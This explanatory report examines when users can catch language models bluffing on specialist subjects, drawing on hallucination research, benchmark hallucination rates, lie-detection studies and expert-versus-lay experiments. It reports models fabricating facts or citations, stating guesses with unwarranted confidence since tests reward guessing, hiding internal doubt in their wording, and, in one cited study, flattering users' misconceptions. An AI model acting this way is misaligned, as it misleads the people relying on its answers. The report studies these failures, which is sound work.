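# When users can and cannot catch a model bluffing about specialist knowledge

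## What a model's bluff is and how catching one is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on almost any specialist subject, from drug dosing to tax law. They learn from large collections of text and write fluently even when that text lacked the information needed to answer. Some of their answers are therefore invented or empty, but read much like sound ones. Researchers usually call the invented ones hallucinations. Whether users notice a bad answer depends on what they know and which checks they apply.

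Take a question from pharmacy. A patient with severe kidney failure needs the antibiotic linezolid. Should the dose be lower than usual? Standard prescribing information recommends no change, although breakdown products of the drug build up in such patients. Here are three bad answers, all made up for this example:

- Yes. The kidneys clear most of the drug, so halve the dose.
- No. Hartmann and colleagues settled the matter in a 2014 trial of 212 dialysis patients.
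- Dosing in kidney failure calls for care. Clinicians should weigh the severity of the infection against the patient's overall condition and monitor closely.

The halved dose is based on an invented fact. The trial of 212 patients does not exist, though the conclusion attributed to it is correct. The advice to weigh and monitor applies to nearly any drug, so it gives the doctor no new information.

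### Bluff, error and lie

A model bluffs, intentionally or not, when it presents an answer as knowledge but lacks the knowledge to back it. The halved dose and the nonexistent trial are fabrications, which are bluffs that state something false or invented. The advice to weigh and monitor is an evasion, a bluff that sounds like an answer but doesn't address the question.

A bluff can also be correct. If a model guesses "no change" without any basis and the guess is right, it has still bluffed, but the user has no false statement to catch, and the measures described below count the answer as sound.

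A model makes an honest error when it has learned something false. For example, if a hundred websites give the same wrong dose, a model trained on them can learn that dose and repeat it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this "garbage in, garbage out" and distinguish it from cases where the needed fact is missing altogether. To illustrate a missing fact, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday in May 2025, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three popular models gave three different titles, each with the wrong year. Such inconsistency is good evidence that an answer isn't based on knowledge. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of knowledge, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

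A liar believes one thing and asserts another in order to mislead. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put uncertainty into words, likens a model's unwarranted confidence to the behaviour of an uncooperative human speaker, but without any intent to deceive. But a model may carry some information about its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's data on GPT-4, a 2023 model, showing that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right, and that the match was worse afterwards. They also point to earlier work in which a model's internal activations helped predict whether its answer was true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) distinguishes a model's confidence scores from its wording, since the scores can be accurate while the wording conveys none of the doubt in them. The model then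 resembles a student who suspects an answer is wrong and writes it down anyway. Calling this lying would require evidence that the model believed something else and aimed to mislead, and a wrong answer alone is not evidence of either.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the habit to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of text in its training data. Their argument for why this produces errors even from flawless data runs through a sorting task. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half errors drawn at random. Use the model itself as the sorter: call a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold, and an error otherwise. A model that sorts badly must be giving some errors high probability or some valid statements low probability, and a model that generates text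 according to those probabilities will then generate errors. In symbols,

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of generated statements that are errors, err_IIV is the share of statements the sorter gets wrong ("IIV" stands for "Is it valid?"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If the model has no way of telling right dates from wrong ones, the sorter does little better than a coin, err_IIV approaches one half, and the bound on the error rate approaches one.

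The same mathematics gives a simpler rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. After pretraining, the model's error rate on these facts should be at least the fraction of them that appeared exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Specialist subjects have many facts of this kind, such as the dose of an uncommon drug, the holding of a minor case, or the melting point of an obscure alloy. Famous facts appear thousands of times and models rarely get them wrong, so a layman who checks one learns little about how accurate the model is on obscure facts.

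None of this makes bluffing inevitable. A lookup table with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it were built to output "I don't know" for everything else. Post-training, the second stage of training, could push a model towards similar restraint, but most tests of language models reward guessing. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, which means that developers who tune models to do well on such tests are tuning them to guess. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an honest "I don't know"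 below a fair answer with invented details. Several of the ten also used language models as graders, which sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and stating the scoring rule: one point for a correct answer, a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and zero for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess is worth p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so guessing earns a model with a 30% chance of being right an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and it does better to abstain. Giving a model web search reduces the number of facts it is missing, but when the search turns up nothing useful, a test that only marks answers right or wrong still rewards a guess.

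### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers, runs a benchmark built around this problem. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it as a test of whether a model recalls facts and abstains when it cannot. The current version has 3,000 questions across business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Its best-known figure is the "hallucination rate", and the name misleads, because most readers will take it for the share of answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

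hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those where it gives a wrong answer, gives a partial answer, or admits that it does not know.

Models differ widely on that measure. At their highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. At the start of that month, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the list, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. A model can know a lot and still bluff often. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy, yet it guessed on well over half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Google limited both Gemini models to selected users at launch, according to Artificial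 Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, so the public had to wait for the models with the lowest rates.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong is a more practical number for users, and it also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives no partial answers. At Astra's rate of 59%, it would answer about 24 of the remaining 40 questions wrongly and decline 16, so 28% of the 84 answers the user sees would be false. At Argon's rate of 4%, fewer than two of about 62 answers would be false, or under 3%.

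OpenAI's own numbers show how much depends on the test. In September 2026 the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%, as Fortune (2026) reported from archived copies of the page. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model that month, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol before it. A figure of this kind is close to meaningless without the questions and the denominator behind it. (The 51% also predates the October revision of AA-Omniscience, so the later 59% need not mean that OpenAI's models got worse.)

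The benchmark is an imperfect count of bluffs as this report defines them. It misses lucky guesses, and it includes honest errors, because a wrong answer counts even if bad training data caused it. Evasion probably lowers the measured rate, because a vague non-answer would most likely be graded as partial or unattempted and so would add only to the denominator.

Still, tests like this one have begun to change the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues complained of. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) also criticized marking that doesn't penalize wrong answers, and found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The firm's overall ranking now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a further 5% to abstaining (one minus the hallucination rate), according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking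 Methodology*. Although abstaining has half the weight of accuracy, a wrong guess lowers the combined score more than a right guess raises it, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions the model failed to get right. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, an extra guess raises the combined score only if it is at least 77% likely to be correct. The ranking's other knowledge test, HLE-Diamond, still scores answers only by whether they match the key.

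### What people check when someone tells them something

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) uses its title as the term for the mental checks that people apply to what others tell them. It compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

Some checks concern the source. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning they have real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning they are willing to share it. Sperber and colleagues note that benevolence can fail through indifference as well as malice, and a bluff is nearer to indifference. Both qualities vary with the subject and the occasion, so ideally a listener would judge them afresh each time, but that takes effort and people often rely on a general impression instead. In one experiment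 they describe, participants judged the trustworthiness of faces shown for a tenth of a second, and those judgements correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. This suggests that quick impressions are stable, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, and people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner.

Other checks concern the content. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, and readers can notice when the sentence conflicts with them. If a friend mentions that Gil is 22 and you had thought Gil was a doctor, you notice the conflict because you know how long medical training takes. This check takes little extra effort because it uses beliefs that comprehension has already activated, but it is limited to those few beliefs. A lay user who reads the false claim that the kidneys clear most of a linezolid dose won't notice a conflict because, unlike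 a pharmacist, they have no belief that contradicts it.

Finally, if the speaker gives reasons, a listener can judge for themselves whether the conclusion follows from them. The advice to halve the dose passes this test, because cutting the dose in kidney failure would make sense if the kidneys cleared most of the drug. But that premise is false, and the user still needs the content check to discover this.

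The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his collaborators argued that people first accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, given time and attention, which would mean they are not vigilant by default. Their participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false definitions as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and that nothing followed from the definition's being false. They cite a later experiment that used statements whose falsity would matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. The reply is a convincing defence of vigilance in everyday talk, but it is less reassuring about specialist subjects. There, a lay reader is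 often in much the same position as Gilbert's participants, because a sentence connects to little else in the reader's mind, whether it is true or false.

Content checks can also reject good information because it is unfamiliar. In *On the Interplay of Gullibility, Plausibility, and Criticism*, Reisinger, Kogler and Jäger (2023) simulated agents who apply these checks to one another's messages. Agents who tested messages for plausibility could form groups that cut others off from the information around them, and checks on the sender's competence overcame this problem. Simulated agents are not people, but the result suggests that rejecting more messages does not necessarily mean judging them better.

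A social check supplements the individual ones. Speakers who mislead people they deal with repeatedly damage their own reputations, because listeners talk to each other. Sperber and colleagues hold that most communication is honest at least partly because listeners' vigilance limits the situations in which dishonesty benefits the speaker. This gives some protection to a listener who cannot assess a claim, since the speaker cannot be sure who else is listening.

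Being caught bluffing has different consequences for a language model than for a person. A person who makes up birthdays is soon embarrassed and learns to say "I'm not sure". Models, as Kalai and colleagues put it, are always in "test-taking" mode, and the tests have mostly rewarded guessing. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper on mixed populations of people and machines, argues that chatbots can produce fluent falsehoods at scale and at little cost, and that this output is only weakly tied to verification or reputational consequences.

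The link is weak but does exist, and it runs through the developer. Customers can leave, testing firms publish hallucination rates, and journalists compare archived web pages. The developer can then train the next model differently. But this kind of reputation works slowly, and it attaches to a product across all subjects at once, so it reveals almost nothing about the model's reliability on linezolid. It also depends on somebody noticing the bluffs. Much of post-training relies on human raters who compare answers, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites evidence that this training biases models towards confident wording, probably because confidence looks helpful to the raters. Raters who cannot recognise a bluff may reward it, whereas human speakers are kept careful by the penalty for bluffing.

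Sperber and colleagues see the speaker's interests as the main danger in human communication, since other people are mistaken no more often than we are. But a user who asks what a chatbot stands to gain from giving a wrong dose will find nothing suspicious. The problem is the chatbot's competence, which is excellent on one question and absent on the next, with no change in tone.

### Scoring the user

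Comparing users requires two separate measures. The hit rate is the share of false or empty answers that a user rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that a user rejects. Accepting a false or empty answer is overreliance, so the rate of overreliance on such answers is one minus the hit rate.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar operators, combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells bad answers from good ones:

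d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A user who rejects bad and good answers at the same rate has a d′ of zero, and higher values mean better discrimination, or sensitivity. Response bias is a user's readiness to reject answers regardless of their quality, and is commonly measured by c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. The value of c is positive for users who lean towards accepting answers and negative for those who lean towards rejecting them. Both measures assume that users' impressions of good and bad answers follow two normal curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real data.

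Suppose a model produces 100 answers, 10 of them false. The numbers below are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| User | False answers rejected (of 10) | Sound answers rejected (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 8 | 9 | 89 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Lay user | 1 | 2 | 89 | 0.73 | 1.65 |
| Same lay user after a warning | about 6 | about 32 | about 64 | 0.73 | 0 |
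| User who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | undefined | undefined |

The expert and the lay user each judge 89 of 100 answers correctly, but the expert catches eight of the ten false answers and the lay user catches only one. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because 90 of the answers are sound, so most correct verdicts come from accepting sound answers. A user who accepted every answer would score 90, higher than either of them. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make gullible users look competent.

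The warned lay user shows why the hit rate is not enough either. After being told that the model often makes things up, this person rejects about six false answers, up from one, but also some 32 sound ones. Sensitivity has not changed, because the extra catches come from rejecting more answers of every kind. The expert catches only slightly more false answers, eight, but nearly half of the expert's rejections are correct, compared with about one in six of the warned user's.

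The expert's results also depend on the model. If the expert's hit rate stays at 80% and the false alarm rate at 10%, about three in four of the expert's rejections are right for the heavy guesser described above, whose answers are 28% false. For the other imaginary model, whose answers are under 3% false, fewer than one in five are right. The expert is equally skilled in both cases, but the second model gives fewer bluffs to find among its good answers. A person who keeps raising false alarms may well stop looking.

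### Who counts as an expert

Studies of people using AI often compare "experts" with "non-experts", and the labels cover at least four different things.

A domain expert has tested, working knowledge of the exact subject of the claim. For the linezolid question, that would be a pharmacist who specialises in infections. An adjacent expert has training in a nearby field, like a vet who knows that animals with failing kidneys need less gentamicin, another antibiotic. The vet has more relevant knowledge than a lay user but may be easier to fool on this question, because the general rule about kidneys and antibiotics makes the halved dose sound right. Like informants, the people checking them can be competent on one topic and not on another, and a job title is a poor guide to which questions someone can judge.

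Self-rated expertise is how much people believe they know, which can differ from how much they do know. Some people even claim familiarity with terms that researchers have invented. A study that recruits experts by self-rating has therefore measured a belief, and there is no reason to expect that belief alone to raise d′. It might well change the bias in either direction, since someone who feels knowledgeable may dismiss answers freely or accept whatever sounds familiar.

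Users can be familiar with AI without knowing the subject they ask about. A programmer who uses chatbots all day may know that they invent references and are more likely to be wrong about obscure facts than famous ones, but know nothing about linezolid. If this familiarity only makes users more suspicious in general, it has the same effect as the warning in the table. They catch more bluffs and raise more false alarms, but their sensitivity doesn't change. Familiarity improves sensitivity only if it directs suspicion towards claims such as the trial of 212 patients, which anyone can search for, and away from statements the model is likely to have right.

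## Judging an answer by its confidence and style

A user who knows nothing about linezolid can still notice whether an answer is fluent or clumsy, confident or hedged. People draw conclusions from these cues whenever they talk to one another, and psychologists have measured how accurate those conclusions are, mostly by asking volunteers to tell lies from truths.

### How well people spot liars

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people with no special training or equipment each judged 16 statements, half of them lies, each lasting just under a minute. Across the studies, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

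A judge who recognises 61% of truths wrongly rejects the other 39%. That makes the hit rate 0.47 and the false alarm rate 0.39, and sensitivity follows from the formula given earlier:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) ≈ −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

Bond and DePaulo calculated an average d′ of 0.24 across the 207 groups of judges with suitable data. That is lower than the d′ of 0.73 for the imaginary lay user who caught only one false answer in ten.

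Outside the laboratory, such a judge would do worse than 54% suggests, because far fewer than half of the statements people meet are lies. Suppose that 50 claims in 1,000 are false. The judge would flag 47% of the false claims, about 24, and 39% of the 950 true ones, about 371. Only 6% of the flagged claims would be false, compared with 5% of all claims. The heavy guesser described earlier gives false answers 28% of the time, and 32% of the answers the judge flagged would be false.

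Practice at catching liars doesn't seem to make people better at it. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists no more accurate than students and other citizens. Accuracy also didn't vary significantly with age, education, experience or confidence, so someone who feels certain they have spotted a liar doesn't seem more likely to be right. Bond and DePaulo looked at 20 comparisons in which professionals and laypeople judged the same statements, and found a gap of 0.025 standard deviations in the laypeople's favour, indistinguishable from zero. The two reviews presumably share many experiments, so they are not two independent confirmations. Across the wider set of studies, professionals accepted somewhat fewer statements as true than laypeople did (52% against 56%), so,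 like the warned user in the earlier table, they were more suspicious but not much better at telling lies from truth.

### Why manner reveals so little

Perhaps judges look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes. Or perhaps they look for the right ones and liars don't show enough of them. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, set these explanations against each other with a "lens model", which measures how strongly a speaker's behaviour goes with lying and how strongly the same behaviour goes with being taken for a liar. Accuracy, expressed as the correlation between actual lying and judged lying, then splits into three factors:

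0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Observable behaviour predicts lying with a correlation of 0.36 and judges' verdicts with a correlation of 0.63. The two sets of predictions agree at 0.93, a figure that roughly measures whether judges weigh the behavioural signs correctly.

Judges weigh the signs almost correctly. A judge who weighed every sign correctly and never wavered would still reach only 0.36. In other fields where researchers have applied the lens model, such as clinical judgement, signs predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If the signs of lying were that reliable, ordinary judges would reach about 0.47. Weak signs are therefore the bigger obstacle, which probably explains why lie-detection training has achieved so little. The 0.93 assumes that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. Hartwig and Bond also give a range of 0.73 to 0.86 for slightly related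 errors, which would mean that judges weigh the signs less well, but the signs would be just as weak.

Judges also have little idea what they are responding to. People all over the world say that liars avert their eyes, yet eye contact was only slightly related to judges' actual verdicts (−0.15). An impression of incompetence (0.59) or ambivalence (0.49) mattered much more. Judges also distrusted statements that were short on detail, and liars do give slightly fewer details. Their typical mistake was to rely too heavily on a valid but weak sign of lying.

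In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Timothy Levine (2022) objects to treating signs one by one, because they come in clusters and a lens model that treats them as independent can give spurious results. He calls the overall impression a cluster gives, such as confidence or friendliness, a person's demeanour. Many people's demeanour doesn't match their honesty. For instance, an honest autistic person may seem deceptive, while a confident extrovert who gives plenty of details may be lying. Levine advises interviewers to ignore both the separate signs and the demeanour, and to listen to what the person is saying.

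### Belief as the default

Judges in these experiments know that some of the statements are lies, because the experimenter has asked them to find the lies. People in conversation usually get no such prompt. According to Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, they believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger they don't even consider that a statement might be false. He thinks this is good on the whole, because communication would hardly work without it and most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually right.

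If the theory is right, the 47% hit rate overstates how well people spot lies. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* puts the success rate at spotting lies in real time close to zero when nobody has raised the possibility of deception. Levine builds partly on Gilbert's disputed view that people believe first and doubt later. A plausible answer about an antibiotic gives a lay user no reason to be suspicious. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may prompt some suspicion, but it appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help the user decide which one to doubt.

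The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's account of testimony requires hearers to monitor a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence before they believe what they are told. *Deception detection research* uses the laboratory results to argue against her theory and any other that relies on the popular picture of how liars behave. If monitoring adds so little, a hearer's justification for trusting strangers must come mostly from something else, perhaps the fact that strangers are usually honest. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is how often it is right about the subject.

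### What raises accuracy

Judges are more accurate when they know something about the subject. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), a report on a review by Levine, describes a 2001 study in which college students went from near chance to 69% correct when the interviews were about issues on their own campuses. In more recent experiments, judges who knew the basic facts of a case reached up to 75%. The gain over 54% is large for this field. The best of the 292 groups that Bond and DePaulo tabulated scored 73%, and they attributed most such outliers to chance.

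Reinhard, Sporer and colleagues (2011), in *Listening, Not Watching*, found the same pattern in four experiments. Participants familiar with the situation a speaker was describing classified both lies and truths more accurately, and this improvement was associated with paying more attention to what speakers said and less to how they behaved. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, connect this to what Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) called "content in context", which means comparing a statement with what is known about the circumstances.

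Levine gives an example from his own field. If an article reported that people detected lies with 36% accuracy, any reader could see that 36% is poor. Levine would want to check the result, because he also knows that it is three standard deviations below the average and that few known mechanisms would push people that far below chance. A police detective with thirty years of interrogations would see the same sentence, written in the same tone, but would have no reason to doubt it without knowing the research literature.

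Evidence can also help observers tell liars from truthful people if the interviewer withholds it at first. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which every volunteer touched a briefcase and some then stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by saying that there were fingerprints on the briefcase, both thieves and innocent volunteers explained them plausibly, and observers couldn't tell the two groups apart. When the interviewer asked about the briefcase without mentioning the fingerprints, thieves often denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence.

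People's memories of lies they have caught partly support this. Sánchez and Masip asked 70 students how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Of the 26 who described a particular lie, 19% had mentioned information such as physical evidence, a confession or a third party's report in their general answer, while 73% mentioned it when describing the lie they caught. Earlier studies had found that such information dominates these memories. In this study the students still mentioned behaviour more often, but people are poor at knowing what they respond to, so their reports about behaviour deserve some doubt.

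Feeling familiar with a situation can apparently improve lie detection even without real knowledge of it. In *Perceived Familiarity with a Judgmental Situation Improves Lie Detection Ability*, Reinhard, Sporer and Scharmach (2013) manipulated only how familiar participants believed they were with a situation, and those who felt familiar were 21% more accurate. A likely explanation is that feeling familiar made them listen to the content instead of watching the speaker, as in the 2011 experiments. A chatbot's user is already reading words and has no speaker to watch, so there is less reason to expect self-rated expertise to bring the same benefit.

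### What carries over from liars to models

All of this research concerns people who set out to deceive, and in most of it the judges could see or hear them. A user reading text on a screen loses little by missing the face and voice. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between judges who read a transcript, judges who heard a recording and judges who saw and heard the speaker. Those who watched silent video did worst. People talking to the liar were not significantly better at spotting lies than outside observers, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard.

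The lack of intent to deceive matters more. Liars know the truth and have to avoid it, and some interview techniques exploit the effort this takes. Hartwig and Bond report that lies became easier to spot when interviewers asked people to tell their story backwards, which is hard to do while making the story up. A model that fabricates a trial of 212 dialysis patients need not be avoiding a truth it knows, so there is little reason to expect it to show the same strain. Comparing the answer with known facts doesn't depend on the speaker's state of mind, so it should work as well on a model as on a human liar.

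Of the signs people use to judge whether to believe each other, detail works least well on language models. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* reports three experiments, and in all of them participants judged statements more accurately when they relied only on how detailed the statements were than when they had no guidance. This rule works on people because convincing details are hard to invent on the spot, but a language model can produce them easily. The nonexistent linezolid trial comes with an author, a year and a patient count, so it looks better supported than a correct answer that just says "no change needed".

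Hesitation is likely to mislead users the other way, into doubting an honest answer. If speakers who seem ambivalent or incompetent look like liars, then a model that admits it isn't sure will seem less credible than one that flatly states something it made up. No lie-detection study tested this on chatbots, but experiments on how users respond to a model's wording suggest the same effect.

A bluffing model may be most like the person the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what they say is true. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes an experiment in which researchers warned participants that the person praising a pizza was either a liar or a bullshitter. Two weeks later, those warned about the bullshitter had a higher opinion of the pizza than those warned about the liar. People seem to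 discount a claim more fully when they know it is a lie than when they know it is bullshit. One experiment about pizza can't establish how users treat chatbots, but an answer they partly dismissed might still influence them.

### How a model's wording changes what users believe

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 participants to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high, and between 50% and 63% of the answers were correct.

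Participants' scores were the "area under the curve", or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Under the assumptions behind d′, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve to a proportion. This puts the participants' d′ between 0.3 and 0.4 and the models' between 0.9 and 1.1. These lay readers did only a little better than people judging liars, and the models' explanations left out much of the information they needed, even though the models contained it.

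In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants believed the more confident answers more, and also the longer ones, but length made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations (median length 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and 0.57 with bare statements of about nine words. The statistical evidence moderately favours there being no real difference.

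Participants interpreted the hedges sensibly, but in this experiment the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to what the model knew. When the researchers later looked only at judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's ratings tracked the truth better than they had with the ordinary explanations. This result is encouraging, though it comes from sorting existing data rather than from a new trial. Participants also gave their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make those answers more accurate. People who don't know a subject can realise that the model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer.

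Participants did slightly worse by overruling the model than they would have done by accepting its answers. They went along with it in 82% of multiple-choice responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Participants did have some sense of where the model was weak, since 39% is well below its usual score.

The models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones write differently, but more recent work still finds that wording strongly influences users. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews studies in which hedges and statements of confidence changed users' trust, their agreement with the model and their performance on the task. This influence helps users only if a hedge means roughly the same thing each time. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* examined five commercial models and found that their use of such phrases depended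 heavily on the conversation and the subject area. "Probably" may therefore reflect a different degree of confidence in an answer about tax law than in one about antibiotics, so a user who has learned how to interpret a model's hedges in one subject can't safely interpret them the same way in another.

Developers could display the model's uncertainty directly instead of leaving users to judge it from the prose, but the results so far are mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments, on the relations an answer asserts, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking either relations or the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking relations also led people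 to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. These people appear to have relied on the markings instead of checking, which leaves them exposed whenever the model is confident and wrong.

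## Checking a claim against one's own knowledge

A user who knows something about the subject can compare an answer with what they already know. The same comparison raised accuracy in the lie-detection studies, and it can work even when the speaker has nothing to hide. It takes three steps, and the user can miss a bluff at each one.

### From claim to verdict

First, the claim has to bring relevant knowledge to mind, as the false claim about linezolid and the kidneys does for a pharmacist but not for a lay user. (Experts can also know the relevant fact and fail to think of it.)

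That knowledge also has to be precise enough to rule the claim out. Adults usually take 600 mg of linezolid twice a day. A lay user with a rough idea of how much a pill weighs might question a dose of 60 grams, but not one of 900 mg. The pharmacist would question both. Expertise narrows the range of answers that seem possible, but a bluff within that range still won't conflict with what the user knows.

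Finally, the reader has to decide whether the claim or the memory is wrong. Suppose that the reader's memory is right on such points with probability m, that the model is right with probability r, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two contradict each other, the memory is more likely to be the correct one if

m(1 − r) > r(1 − m), which simplifies to m > r.

A student who is right 80% of the time should defer to a model that is right 90% of the time, but not to one that is right 60% of the time. This policy is sensible, but a student who follows it will sometimes notice a bluff and accept it anyway. The student also needs to know how often the model is right about the subject in question. A user who has mostly asked about famous facts will overestimate the model's accuracy on an uncommon drug and defer to it when their own memory is right.

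Of the three bad answers about linezolid, the halved dose is the easiest for a pharmacist to catch, though it may still fool the vet described earlier.

The invented trial of 212 dialysis patients is harder to catch because a specialist has no memory of a real trial to check it against. A specialist might think "I would have heard of a trial that settled this", but that inference is only as reliable as their knowledge of the literature. The trial's supposed conclusion is also correct, so it agrees with what the specialist knows. Models are most likely to invent details about facts that rarely appear in print, and readers are unlikely to know those facts either.

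The advice to weigh the severity of the infection and monitor closely is true, so comparing it with one's knowledge reveals no fault.

Some fabrications contradict an earlier sentence of the same answer, so every reader has the knowledge needed to catch them. Others agree with something the reader wrongly believes, so checking them against that belief won't expose the error. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports an experiment in which novices worked on a complex problem with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The endorsing chatbot led them to rely on unhelpful answers and perform poorly, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice the flattery.

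### How much a health degree helps

*MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without medical training on the same answers. The researchers took 2,077 health questions from three existing collections and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, write answers with deliberate faults. The faulty answers contradicted established facts, contradicted themselves or strayed from the question. They make up about 74% of the finished collection.

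Thirty people with health or medical degrees and thirty without judged a sample of 500 question-answer pairs. Each person had two hours to judge 50 pairs, and three people from each group judged each pair. They said whether the answer contained a hallucination and marked any hallucinated words.

| Question set | Accuracy, experts | Accuracy, lay people | Macro-F1, experts | Macro-F1, lay people | Hit rate minus false alarm rate, experts | Hit rate minus false alarm rate, lay people |
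|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (written by medical experts) | 81% | 67% | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| LiveQA (real questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine) | 59% | 51% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MedicationQA (real consumer questions, mostly about drugs) | 73% | 58% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Overall, the experts reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 and the lay people 0.57. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of answers labeled faulty that really are faulty, and recall R is the share of faulty answers that are found. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for faulty answers and the F1 for sound ones. Macro-F1 is a better measure here than accuracy. If the sample had the same mix of faulty and sound answers as the full collection, someone who called every answer faulty would be right 74% of the time, more often than the experts were on two of the three sets,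 but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

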